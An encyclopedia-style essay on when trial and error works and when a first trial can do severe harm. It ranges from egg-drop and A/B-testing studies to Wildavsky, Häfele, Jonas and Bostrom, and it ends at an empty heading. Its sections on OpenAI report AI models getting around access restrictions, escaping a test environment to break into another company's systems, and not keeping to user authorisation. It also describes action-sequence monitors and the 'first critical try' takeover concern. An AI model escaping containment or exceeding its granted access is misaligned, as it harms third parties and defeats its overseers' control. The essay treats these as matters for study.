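# Exploration and iteration where a first trial can do severe harm

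## Why trial and error is the normal method, and what it needs to work

Trial and error is learning by acting, observing what fails and changing the next attempt. Repeating this over successive versions of one design is usually called iteration. Scientists work this way on theories and engineers on machines, and programmers may revise their code many times a day. In most fields the method is uncontroversial, because somebody notices a bad version and makes the next one a little better. The method becomes doubtful where an early trial can do severe harm, especially harm that people cannot undo or do not notice until late. The standard disputed cases are nuclear weapons tests, experiments on dangerous pathogens and research on advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

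### The loop in science and in software

In one round of trial and error, somebody proposes a thing, tries it, observes how it fails and revises the proposal for the next round. For example, a chemist whose reaction yields too little suspects the temperature, runs it ten degrees cooler and compares the two yields. James Lind's scurvy trial, which Dmitriev (2016) retells in a talk on experimentation at Microsoft, followed the same steps. Lind had noticed that sailors on Mediterranean ships did not get scurvy, so he gave citrus fruit to some sailors and left others on their regular diet. If both groups had got scurvy at the same rate, he would have had to drop the idea and look for some other difference between the ships. Without the comparison group, a recovery could have had any number of causes.

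The philosopher Karl Popper made this loop into a general account of how knowledge grows. On his view a scientific theory is a conjecture, a guess at the answer to some problem. No number of favourable observations can prove it, or even make it probable, but a failed prediction can refute it. Scientists therefore make progress by trying to break their own theories. *Critical rationalism*, an introduction to Popper's thought, gives the schema that he used in his later writings:

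P1 → TT → EE → P2

P1 is the initial problem, TT a tentative theory, EE the elimination of errors through criticism and testing, and P2 the new problem that emerges. Scientists do not always work this way. Some gather observations with no clear problem in mind, and others defend a favorite theory long after it has run into difficulties. Still, the account has had distinguished admirers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* records that Hermann Bondi thought there was nothing more to scientific method than what Popper had said.

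Popper also compared the growth of knowledge with evolution. An animal with a bad adaptation dies of it, but a person can put a guess into words, let other people criticize it, and abandon it when it fails. This lets people survive their mistakes, as long as testing the guess does not kill anyone.

Software developers adopted iteration after using the waterfall model, which mostly lacked it. In that model a team writes down the requirements, designs the product, builds it, fixes the bugs and ships it, in that order. Chilton (2019), in *Iterative Design*, a university lecture, grants that the sequence is simple and linear, but asks what happens to a team designing a new phone if the touch screen turns out to be impossible to build, or the hardware weighs thirty pounds. Under the waterfall model the team learns this after it has committed to everything else. In Barry Boehm's 1988 spiral model,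 the team works in rounds and uses each one to experiment with the next biggest risk. The phone team would find out whether touch works before choosing the colour gradient on the icons.

Once software ran on web servers, each round of trial and error could become very short. *Towards Continuous Compounding Effects and Agile Practices in Educational Experimentation* (2021) reports that cheap platforms for running experiments helped to shorten release cycles from six months to several releases a day. The typical experiment on these platforms is the A/B test, or online controlled experiment. *A/B Testing* (2023), a systematic review, defines it as a form of hypothesis testing in which a firm evaluates two variants of a piece of software in the field, using measures such as click rates. Usually, some visitors see the old page and others, chosen at random, see the new one. As in Lind's trial,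 groups receive different treatments and their results are compared. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) note in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* that large companies start more than a hundred such treatments every working day.

### Evidence that the loop beats planning

Designers have an adage that "enlightened trial and error outperforms the planning of flawless intellect". In *The Efficacy of Prototyping Under Time Constraints* (2009), Dow, Heddleston and Klemmer tested it in a randomised experiment. They asked 28 students to build a vessel from pipe cleaners, rubber bands, popsicle sticks and similar materials that would protect a raw egg from a fall. Everyone had 25 minutes to design and then 15 minutes to build the final version from fresh materials. The researchers gave students in the iteration group a full carton of eggs and encouraged them to run test drops from the fifth minute on.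 They gave each student in the other group one egg, which had to be saved for the final drop.

The researchers then dropped each vessel from one foot, two feet and so on until the egg cracked. The iterating group's vessels survived falls of 6.1 feet on average, compared with 3.3 feet for the others (p < 0.03). Novices who could test reached 4.3 feet, slightly more than the 3.8 feet of students who had done the exercise before but could not test this time. Experienced students who could also test reached 8.7 feet.

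This is a small study of a task that takes an hour, and Dow and colleagues acknowledge that real design work is more social, takes longer and often lacks such a clear measure of success. They also cannot tell how much of the gain came from discovering flaws and how much from practice at building the same object several times. Most students picked one concept early and kept improving it, and several insisted that no other design was possible, which counts against the idea that iteration is a way of searching widely.

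Evidence on a much larger scale comes from firms that run A/B tests. Kohavi and colleagues collected published estimates of how often a tested idea turns out to improve the measure that the firm cares about:

| Source of the estimate | Ideas that succeed | Ideas that do not | "Wins" that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 67% | 5.9% |
| Avinash Kaushik, a web analyst | 20% | 80% | 11.1% |
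| Bing | 15% | 85% | 15.0% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 90% | 22.0% |
| Airbnb Search | 8% | 92% | 26.4% |

The last column needs some explaining. Suppose that a firm tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 really help and 900 do nothing. A well-run test with the usual settings detects 80% of the real improvements, which makes 80, and by chance also flags 2.5% of the useless ideas as improvements, which makes about 22. Of the 102 or so apparent wins, 22% are therefore false. In general, if π is the share of ideas with no effect, α the chance that a useless idea passes and 1 − β the chance that a good one does, the false share is

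απ / (απ + (1 − β)(1 − π)).

The rarer good ideas are, the less a single success proves, which is one reason why firms repeat surprising results.

Kohavi and colleagues call these success rates ballpark estimates, since each company counts in its own way. Several of the figures come from Kohavi's earlier work at Microsoft and Bing, so they are less independent than the table suggests. They do agree that most ideas fail. Bing (2013) put the share of ideas that move their intended measure at under a third, and lower in a product that engineers had already optimised. "Failure" here mostly means that nothing improved, but some ideas did harm. Stitch Fix's *The Sobering Truth about the Impact of your Business Ideas* (2021) quotes Microsoft's finding that about a third of its ideas helped, a third did nothing and a third made matters worse.

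Professionals thought these ideas good enough to build, and if they could reliably judge ideas in advance, most of these would not have reached a test. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* concludes that ranking ideas beforehand may work less well than most people believe. The 2021 paper on educational experimentation also finds no strong correlation between the effort of coding an idea and its value, and cites small changes to Google's colour scheme that were worth over $200 million a year. When value is this hard to predict, it makes sense to try many ideas and drop most of them quickly. *Navigating the Evaluation Funnel to Optimize Iteration Speed for Recommender Systems* (2024) adds that it is often much easier to find evidence that an idea has failed than enough evidence that it has succeeded, so a team gains speed mainly by discarding failures early.

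All of this evidence comes from settings where a failed trial wastes an egg or loses some clicks. It strongly supports the method under those conditions but is of little use for judging it under others.

### Five conditions

In his essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes the same loop and agrees that it works well in most fields, but he is concerned with AI systems for which it might fail. The political scientists Morone and Woodhouse (1988) had reached a similar conclusion in *Averting Catastrophe*, which examines the regulation of chemicals and nuclear power. They argued that complex decisions need trial and error because the initial uncertainties are so great that even good planning can't prevent every error. They also listed features of environmental hazards that make trial and error fail. Reversing that list and combining it with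 the examples of the egg drops and the web pages suggests that the loop relies on five conditions: the failure is visible, it appears soon, its damage stays within bounds, people can survive and repair it, and they can learn something from it for the next trial.

Trial and error works only if people notice the failures. A leak behind plaster can go unnoticed until the wall is rotten. Failures can also be missed when there are too many things to watch. Morone and Woodhouse counted more than sixty thousand chemicals in commercial use in the United States, too many for anyone to watch each one closely.

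Quick feedback matters because people keep acting while they wait for it. When a shower is at the end of a long pipe, a bather may turn the tap further because the water is still cold, and be scalded half a minute later. Persuasive evidence that the pesticide DDT was harmful took some twenty-five years to accumulate, and farmers went on spraying in the meantime. The delay was even longer for lead and asbestos. A longer delay lets more damage build up before correction begins.

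A cook tries a new recipe at a family supper rather than a wedding so that a mistake affects fewer people. An A/B test that shows a new page to one visitor in a hundred limits harm in the same way. When a trial has no natural limit, people build one. Containment is the general term for physical, technical or procedural barriers meant to keep a trial's effects inside it, such as a laboratory's sealed cabinet or a computer cut off from the internet. Some trials have no such boundary, such as the release of a chemical that spreads through the upper atmosphere and exposes everyone on Earth to the trial's effects.

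Suppose an engineer releases a new checkout page for an online shop and orders drop. She restores the old version within minutes, and the shop loses a few customers but carries on. Whether damage can be repaired is a separate question from how large it is. An hour's outage can affect users all over the world and do no lasting harm, while the loss of one species in one valley is small in extent but permanent. Irreversible harm is damage that cannot be undone on any timescale that matters to those harmed. A drinking-water aquifer that takes centuries to recover from contamination is irreversibly harmed by this definition, even though it will eventually be clean. The most extreme case is existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. If such a catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to revise the design, or nobody with the power to do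 so.

People can still learn nothing from a failure that meets all these requirements. One student in the egg study braced his egg in a square wooden frame, and it broke when dropped from one foot. He added a platform and a parachute but kept the frame, and the egg kept breaking at low heights. His failures were immediate, minor and obvious, but he never worked out that the frame itself was cracking the egg. Statistical noise can also make a trial uninformative. Kohavi and colleagues criticise an A/B test that appeared to raise a website's conversion rate by 337%, with 3 conversions among 82 visitors on the old page and 12 among 75 on the new one. They calculate that the test would have needed about 41,600 visitors on each page to reliably detect even a generous 10% improvement. Even using the most favourable success rate in their table, they put the chance that the apparent improvement was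 false at 63%.

Management research has a similar list. In *Learning Through Failure*, the organisational scholar Sitkin (1992) wrote of a "strategy of small losses". Psych Safety summarises his criteria for an intelligent failure: it comes from planned action, has an uncertain outcome, is modest in scale, gets a quick response, and happens in a domain familiar enough to learn from. The last criterion is especially relevant to new technologies, because people who do not yet understand a field may be unable to interpret its failures.

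The five conditions are matters of degree, and a trial can lack one of them without ending in disaster. Morone and Woodhouse were surprised to find that risky civilian technologies had so far caused no catastrophe in the United States. They credited this partly to deliberate strategies, such as protecting against the worst outcomes in advance and testing early where possible. These strategies gave some of the protection that waiting for errors could not.

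### What a trial is worth, and four positions

Exploration is acting partly to gain information, while giving up what the best-known option would yield. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before making a decision. In an invented example, a change has a 10% chance of earning a firm 100 and a 90% chance of losing it 20. Adopting the change without testing it has an expected value of 10 − 18 = −8, so the firm should leave things as they are and earn nothing. If a reliable test comes first, the firm adopts the change only in the good case, and its expected gain is 10. The information is therefore worth 10, and a test that costs less than that is worth running even though the change will probably fail. But if the test itself carries a 1% chance of losing 5,000, that risk adds an expected cost of 50, which is more than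 the information is worth.

People who agree on this arithmetic still disagree about dangerous fields, because they differ on how likely the large loss is, whether barriers can shrink it, and whether there is a safer way to learn the same thing. They take four broad positions, and one person may hold different positions on different technologies. Some would keep learning by trial even where the stakes are high, because they doubt that safety can come from anywhere else. Others believe that certain errors cannot be learned from, so the first serious attempt has to succeed. A third group would explore in stages, with small, contained trials before large ones. A fourth would withhold some knowledge altogether, because they think true information can be a hazard once it spreads.

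## The case for learning by trial and error even in dangerous fields

Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, gave one of the best-known defences of trial and error in dangerous fields. He complained that people who argue for caution usually count the harm a new technology might do but leave out the harm people still suffer without it. He argued that a society that forbids risky trials keeps its existing dangers and gives up its main way of reducing them.

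### Wildavsky's argument

Wildavsky made the core of this case in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* dated 1 April 1979, a few days after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. He denied that the accident refuted his earlier article, "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All", as it appeared to. He opposed the rule that the letter's title describes, under which nobody may try something new until they can guarantee that it will do no harm. Nobody can give that guarantee, because much of the knowledge it requires would have to come from using the thing. Early models are unreliable, people find the faults by running them, and later models are safer as a result. If nobody may build the first generation, designers have nothing to learn from when they plan the second. Wildavsky thought that the steam engine would have failed such a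 test.

Wildavsky's book *Searching for Safety* (1988) develops the complaint into a theory. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short 1990), a critical review, sets out the book's three principles: nobody can be certain of consequences, the same objects bring both safety and harm, and a whole system stays safe only if its parts take risks.

The principle of uncertainty is about prediction. To prevent a harm, people need to know what will happen, how likely it is and what would stop it. In a radio interview, Social Thought's *Aaron Wildavsky*, he recalled looking for any important development in his lifetime that somebody had predicted, such as the computer revolution or nuclear warfare, and finding none. (This is too strong. H. G. Wells and Leo Szilard both wrote about atomic bombs before anyone had built one.)

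The same measure can both protect people and harm them, as chlorine does. Water companies add it to kill germs, and it forms traces of chloroform, a weak carcinogen. Banning chlorine would remove a tiny risk of cancer and bring back the diseases it prevents. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a sympathetic review of Wildavsky's book, lists similar trade-offs. When regulators ban the sweetener cyclamate, people eat more saccharin. When they block nuclear plants, utilities burn more coal, and when needless precautions raise air fares, more people drive. Since every available choice does some harm, Wildavsky wanted people to choose by net benefit.

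He called the principle about parts and wholes the rule of sacrifice. In a market, many firms try things, most do badly, and the survivors copy whatever worked. The economy as a whole becomes sturdier because some firms fail. If a government protects every firm from failure, the economy loses its ability to adapt to new dangers.

Wildavsky used these principles to contrast anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them, with resilience, which means coping with harm after it occurs and learning from it. A society that anticipates spends its resources on particular dangers, and those resources are wasted if the dangers never arrive. A resilient society builds up wealth, knowledge and organisations that it can use against dangers nobody foresaw. In his example, nobody could have prepared a remedy for AIDS before the disease appeared, but an existing biotechnology industry gave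 researchers a starting point.

The main evidence for trial and error is that industrial societies have become much safer while introducing one new hazard after another. In their encyclopedia article *Risk and Safety*, Wildavsky and Wildavsky report that the annual death rate in the United States fell from about 1,622 per 100,000 people in 1900–04 to 840 in 2003. The rate for tuberculosis fell from 185 to 0.3. The rate for cancer rose from 68 to 191, which they attribute largely to people living long enough to get it. They add that people in rich countries are healthier than people in poor ones, and that a strategy that makes a country poorer will tend to make it sicker.

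These figures show an improvement, but not that trial and error caused it. Short objects that scientists discovered many of the "new" hazards through careful monitoring, and that governments made much of this monitoring possible by acting in advance. Wildavsky himself counted public-health measures as justified prevention, so some of the improvement came from the strategy he was arguing against. Short also doubts that firms learn from their errors as readily as the theory requires, since they often have short-term reasons to cut corners. And an average gain for society may be little comfort to people harmed by someone else's trial. Wildavsky admitted that he was counting total benefits and harms and said little about how they were distributed.

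Wildavsky also told Social Thought that people should prevent a danger when they know what will happen, how and when, and what to do about it, provided that the remedy wouldn't do more harm than the danger. If they can predict a danger but have no good remedy, or have a remedy for something they can't predict, he still leaned towards resilience. In *Searching for Safety*, he agrees that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Even in the 1979 letter, he would have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the energy industry, because he wanted several sources of energy in case one failed. He therefore strongly presumes in favour of trials, but good enough knowledge of a particular danger can override that presumption.

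### What a delay can cost

In one medical case, researchers can count the deaths caused by a delay. Most heart attacks happen when a clot blocks an artery that feeds the heart. Streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots, can reopen the artery. Doctors began testing it on heart attack patients around 1960, mostly in trials too small to be conclusive.

Lau, Antman and colleagues (1992), in *Cumulative Meta-Analysis of Therapeutic Trials for Myocardial Infarction*, combined the results of these trials one by one, in the order they finished. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients already showed a statistically significant benefit, with the odds of death about a quarter lower on the drug. By 1988, another 25 trials had enrolled 34,542 more patients and barely changed the estimate. The US Food and Drug Administration did not approve the intravenous treatment for heart attacks until 1987.

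The ISIS-2 Collaborative Group published the largest of the late trials in 1988. Of the 8,592 patients who received streptokinase, 791 (9.2%) died of heart attack, stroke or another vascular cause within five weeks, compared with 1,029 (12.0%) of the 8,595 who received a placebo. That is about 28 fewer deaths for every 1,000 patients treated. In a hypothetical country with 100,000 suitable patients a year, going without the drug would mean about 2,800 additional deaths a year, or about 39,000 over the fourteen years from 1973 to 1987.

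The real number is uncertain, because other heart treatments were changing over those years and not every patient reached a hospital in time. Blame is also hard to place, because the evidence in 1973 was a handful of small trials that seemed to disagree, and few people then pooled results as Lau and colleagues later did. So the delay came partly from failing to learn from trials that doctors had already run. Still, Wildavsky's worry applies to these deaths, because a patient who dies for lack of a new drug looks like any other heart attack victim and causes none of the scandal that follows when a new drug kills someone.

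Doctors made the opposite mistake with a different group of heart drugs. Heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors gave some of them encainide or flecainide to suppress the irregular beats. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) compared the drugs with a placebo in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. After ten months on average, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. Doctors had already prescribed the drugs because the theory was plausible, and no individual doctor could have noticed the extra deaths among patients who were so ill.

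Together the two cases make a good argument for running trials early and with a comparison group, but a weaker one for letting people use new things and waiting to see what happens. In both cases, the number of patients who took the drug limited the damage.

### Small steps in politics

Wildavsky's view has precedents in political theory. Karl Popper argued that science progresses by refuting guesses, and he applied the same idea to politics in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted "piecemeal social engineering" with the utopian kind. A utopian planner has a blueprint for the whole of society and changes everything at once. When things go badly, nobody can tell which change was responsible, and the planner, who needs great power to carry out the blueprint, has a strong motive to silence people who complain. A piecemeal engineer reforms one institution at a time, such as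 health insurance or the criminal courts, and aims at the worst existing evils rather than at an ideal. Popper favored small reforms because people can see what each one did, and because a mistake does limited damage and is fairly easy to correct.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom came to a similar conclusion by watching officials at work. *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) argues against the "rational-comprehensive" approach, which had dominated research and teaching in public administration, according to Texas Politics' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation*. Under that approach, an official lists all the goals and all the possible policies, works out the consequences of each policy and picks the best. Lindblom argued that nobody has the time or knowledge to do this. Officials instead compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, choose one,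 see what happens and adjust, which is now called incrementalism. Lindblom thought this avoids serious lasting mistakes, because past steps give some idea of what the next will do and officials can often reverse a small step quickly.

Popper and Lindblom give only limited support to dangerous trials, because both recommended small steps so that the errors would be small. Wildavsky applied the method to nuclear power and genetic engineering, where small steps may be harder to find. Morone and Woodhouse, who had worked for Lindblom at Yale and thanked Wildavsky for advice on their book, thought that regulators in the United States had found some. They report that the Three Mile Island accident exposed people living within fifty miles to, on average, less than 1% of the radiation they get from natural sources in a year. But they also credited precautions against the worst outcomes, so their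 account combines anticipation with trial and error.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defends a version of trial and error that it calls iterative deployment. It releases AI systems in steps, studies how people use and misuse them, and applies the lessons to later systems. *Our approach to AI safety*, an early OpenAI statement, also argues that people need time to adjust to more capable AI and can discuss it better once they have used it.

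OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) gives the company's fuller reasoning. OpenAI had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person, to arrive as a sudden jump. If so, developers can only practice for the jump by treating today's weak systems with more caution than they seem to need, as OpenAI did when it at first withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. By 2025 the company had come to see AGI as one point in a continuous series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and real users will find problems that laboratory tests would miss. OpenAI concluded that deployment helps safety, as long as progress is continuous.

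Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to where this puts the burden of proof. Fortune (2025) reported his view that the document favours releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. While Wildavsky had accused his opponents of demanding proof that a technology is harmless, Brundage worried that the company would demand proof of harm, which may be just as hard to get before the harm occurs.

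About a month after Brundage's criticism, OpenAI spelled out an exception for some dangers in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It lists five criteria for capabilities the company should prepare for in advance: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last covers harms that leave no time to react or cannot be put right. This is close to Wildavsky's own exception, although he put more weight on whether people can predict the harm.

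OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case that the company took as support for its method. In a limited internal trial, a model that can work alone for long periods did things that earlier tests had missed, such as getting around restrictions on its access to outside systems. OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions, since each action can look harmless by itself. When engineers replayed some of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

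This is trial and error working much as Wildavsky described, since the tests alone would not have exposed the problem. But this is the company's account of its own product, and the trial that worked was small and closely watched. The example supports limited use before release much more than it supports releasing a product to learn from it.

OpenAI's practice moved in that direction over the following months, after models it was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and use by outsiders, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The company now also prepares safety cases before starting an activity. These are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that the activity is acceptably safe.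 It trains its frontier models, the most capable ones, without live access to the internet. It had already held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably keep to what users had authorised, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI accepts that these measures slow its releases. It still learns from use, but it now wants evidence of safety before it widens access, which brings it closer to those who favour exploring in stages.

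### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend resilience on different grounds. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. After a model improves in the laboratory, firms have to build products around it, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little until they redesigned their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm and regulators demand evidence. This slowness gives people time to notice failures while they are still small.

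Based on this forecast, they favour steps that would help whether or not the worst fears are right, such as stronger defences against cyberattacks, better reporting of incidents and more research on how people actually use AI. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in the hands of a few trusted organisations, arguing that this creates single points of failure and leaves fewer people able to study the technology and build defences. They do not rule out catastrophe, but they argue that drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence would make the world less safe if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, which they think much more likely.

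In a follow-up guide in September 2025, the two authors clarified that by "normal" they did not mean harmless or predictable. Two months later they published a joint statement with several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves itself very quickly. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived and spread soon. They still disagreed about how likely that is.

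Slow diffusion is a good reason to expect that people can correct many harms from the use of AI, such as bad medical advice or biased hiring. It offers less protection against harm that starts at the developer. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, so slow adoption by hospitals or factories would have made no difference. Anyone who relies on resilience also needs barriers around the tests.

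### The objection from errors too large to survive

Critics object that this position assumes errors small enough to survive. Engineers are left to study a reactor accident, and other firms remain when one fails, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that existential risks leave no such chance to learn. The objection is especially awkward for Wildavsky's rule of sacrifice, which has parts of a system take risks so that the whole will be safer. A trial that endangers everyone at once has no separate part to sacrifice. Short makes the related point that backup systems work only if one can fail without bringing down the others.

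Wildavsky had seen the problem ten years before the book, in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978). He and Weiner accept that if the slightest error could spread into catastrophe, people would have to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. But they add that people can imagine a potentially endless number of dangers, of which only a limited number actually appear. A society that prepares for all of them may have little capacity left to deal with the few that are real.

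This reply depends on the claim that unrecoverable errors are rare and hard to identify in advance. Genetic engineering was Wildavsky's favourite example. In the 1970s, some scientists feared that spliced genes would start new epidemics. By 1988, Morone and Woodhouse reported thousands of experiments without any known health problem and thought the burden of proof had shifted to the critics. A permanent ban on the research would have prevented no known disaster, and it would have blocked some valuable medicines, including the insulin that bacteria now make for people with diabetes.

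However, a clean record is weak evidence about very rare disasters. If each experiment had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be about a 74% chance of completing 3,000 experiments without one. The record shows that the most alarming forecasts were wrong, but it doesn't rule out a risk that would matter a great deal if the worst outcome were bad enough.

Defenders of trial and error may be right that most alarms about new technologies are false, but ignoring them can still be a mistake. Suppose one of 200 new technologies would cause a catastrophe. Regulators have a 90% chance of spotting it, but they also wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones, or about 20. If they ban everything they flag, society loses 20 useful technologies for a 90% chance of stopping the catastrophe. If each useful technology is worth V and the catastrophe would do L in harm, the ban is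 worthwhile only when 0.9L is greater than 20V, or when L is more than about 22 times V. The harm from a contaminated river may well fall below that threshold, while human extinction would be far above it.

Their reply works best against vague fears about a technology in general, where anyone can imagine one more disaster. It is less convincing when someone can describe how a particular trial would cause lasting harm, for instance by releasing a virus that spreads easily and kills many of the people it infects. By Wildavsky's own test, people should prevent a harm when they know what could happen and have a workable way to stop it.

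## The case that some errors leave no chance to learn

In the early 1970s, two scientists who supported nuclear power asked how engineers could make a reactor safe when letting one fail was too dangerous. Philosophers later extended the question to technologies that might end civilisation. Their case against trial and error grew stronger as the disasters they considered grew larger, but they had less direct evidence to support it.

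### Questions that no experiment can settle

Alvin Weinberg, a nuclear physicist who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, used "trans-scientific" for factual questions that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. *Trans-science as a Vocation*, a later article on expertise, points out that he wrote *Science and Trans-Science* (1972) at a time of growing public worry.

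In one of his examples, experiments at high doses had found that about 30 roentgens of X-rays double the natural mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly limit that regulators then accepted for the public, would raise the rate by 0.5%. To check this directly, researchers would need about eight billion mice at the 95% confidence level, or 195 million at 60%. The numbers are so large because detecting an effect half the size takes roughly four times as many animals. Even if the researchers found no effect, they could not conclude that the dose was harmless, only that any harm was probably too small for them to detect.

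Very rare accidents raise the same difficulty. Engineers estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at around one in ten million per reactor per year by tracing how one failed component might lead to another and combining the known failure rates. Weinberg distrusted such estimates, partly because nobody could prove that the engineers had thought of every way a reactor could fail. Measuring the rate directly would require running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, with only one accident expected in that time. Some projects are also too large to test first. A manufacturer can build a full-scale prototype of a jet engine and fix what goes wrong, but nobody builds a trial version of the Aswan Dam and watches it for a century to see whether it cracks.

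None of this makes trial and error dangerous in itself. The mouse experiment is impractical because of its cost, and it would harm only the mice. Brooks (1972), in a letter also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, asked Weinberg to separate the questions science can never answer from those it cannot answer yet. Weinberg saw that engineers could sometimes make a question matter less. By the time he wrote, they could build reactors that released a hundredth or less of the radiation the original rules allowed, so the dispute over low doses had lost much of its importance. For the questions that remained, he favoured public hearings at which experts on opposite sides question one another.

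### Why engineers could not let reactors fail

Wolf Häfele, a German physicist who had designed reactors, asked in *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges* (1973) why some risk remains even when engineers understand a machine very well. He distinguished laws of nature from particular circumstances. Newton's laws cover every falling apple, but to predict how one apple will fall, somebody has to measure where it starts and how it is moving. Similarly, an engineer may know exactly how control rods work without knowing every flaw in a particular rod, or what else will have gone wrong when the operators need it. Engineers can make a failure as unlikely as they like by adding backup systems, but they cannot make it impossible. Häfele called the risk that remains the residual risk.

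Engineers usually deal with unknown circumstances by trial and error. Häfele thought this unacceptable for reactors because the consequences of an error would reach too far. He wrote that "every country is too small for that" and that eventually the globe would be too.

Reactor engineers could partly get round this by testing the pressure vessel, the pumps and the control rods separately, but the assembled parts interact in ways that separate tests don't cover. If engineers test a whole plant, the result depends on so many details of that plant and that day that they can conclude little about any other. At the extreme, Häfele wrote, they learn only that a given device worked at a particular time and place. He coined the term "hypotheticality" for this situation, in which people have to act on arguments they can never fully check. He thought nuclear strategists had faced it first, because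 they could not practise by fighting nuclear wars. He expected it to spread well beyond nuclear power, for example to human effects on the climate.

Häfele still wanted reactors, and he proposed to judge their residual risk by "embedding" it, which means comparing it with the risks of ordinary life and of the alternatives. The public limit of 5 millirems a year is small compared with the roughly 120 that people receive from nature, and moving from Pittsburgh to the Smoky Mountains adds another 50. Critics of nuclear power had multiplied small doses by large populations to predict thousands of cancers. Häfele applied the same method to the sulphur dioxide from fossil fuels and got 60,000 deaths a year in the United States. He thought that both calculations were highly hypothetical, but that anyone who accepted the first should also worry about the second.

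He also proposed formal debate, modeled on American licensing hearings, in which repeated criticism takes the place of repeated failure. Designers have to defend a particular plant against determined opponents, by a deadline, before a body that can refuse permission. Häfele had tried to anticipate the objections by thinking hard and consulting members of the licensing bodies, but found that this was not enough.

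This is an attractive substitute, but a hearing can catch only the failures that somebody imagines. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open, but an indicator light led the operators to think it had closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling water that the reactor needed. Their training had not prepared them for this. Häfele moves from saying that learning by accident is unacceptable to saying that it is no longer possible, and the accident also counts against this stronger claim. Chernobyl did terrible harm, but people survived to learn from it, and engineers changed equipment and training afterward, as they did after Three Mile Island and Fukushima.

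### Jonas and the bad prognosis

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that when the stakes are high enough and forecasts of a technology's distant effects disagree, people should give the bad forecast priority over the good one.

Jonas based part of his argument on evolution, which works by small steps and can continue despite countless mistakes because no single step puts everything at risk. Modern technology takes large steps quickly, which leaves less time for correction. Jonas also thought that people are free to begin a development but soon lose much of their freedom to stop it, as industries and habits grow up around it. His main reason was ethical. A person may gamble with her own savings, and to some extent with other people's interests, but nobody may risk the existence of humanity. Future people have not agreed to the bet, and Jonas believed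 that humanity has a duty to go on existing, which it may not set aside for greater comfort. He did allow leaders to take enormous risks to avert a supreme evil, but never merely to improve a tolerable situation.

Jonas went further than Häfele here. Häfele would compare a reactor's residual risk with the risks of coal, while Jonas would reject a technology if one possible outcome were bad enough, even if that outcome were unlikely.

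### From reactors to extinction

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal for its victims, and an existential risk is global and terminal. Bostrom argued that people have no practice in handling existential risks, because human habits of caution come from things that happened many times, such as epidemics, poisonous foods and car accidents. He put Chernobyl and both world wars on the same list, and survivors could change what they did after each of these.

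An existential catastrophe leaves no chance to learn from it. Bostrom therefore rejected the reactive approach of "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience". He wanted people to anticipate new threats, take decisive preventive action, and accept its moral and economic drawbacks. He expected them to do too little, because people may not be afraid enough of a disaster nobody has ever witnessed, and because everyone benefits from protection whether or not they paid for it.

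Almost by definition, nobody can learn from extinction. But Bostrom's conclusion also requires that people could not learn enough from smaller accidents of the same kind, near misses or tests of the parts. Researchers who fear an AI takeover make that claim about the first critical try, the first occasion on which an AI system could take over if it tried, so that nobody could correct a failure afterwards. The claim may be false for other dangers. For example, people can learn a good deal from a laboratory leak that infects three people about how to prevent one that infects millions.

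The philosopher Toby Ord restated Bostrom's point for a wider public in *The Precipice* (2020). He wrote that existential risks require "foresight rather than trial and error" because they allow no second chances. They also require cooperation between countries and generations, because a danger that one generation avoids can still destroy a later one, and even a small risk adds up to a large one if people run it often enough.

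Ord did not consider COVID-19 a plausible existential threat. When Axios (2020) interviewed him about it in *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic*, he said that people mostly learn by trial and error, but that this works only while they still feel the sting. A society can survive a disaster and learn from it, then forget the lesson before the next one.

### The urn of inventions

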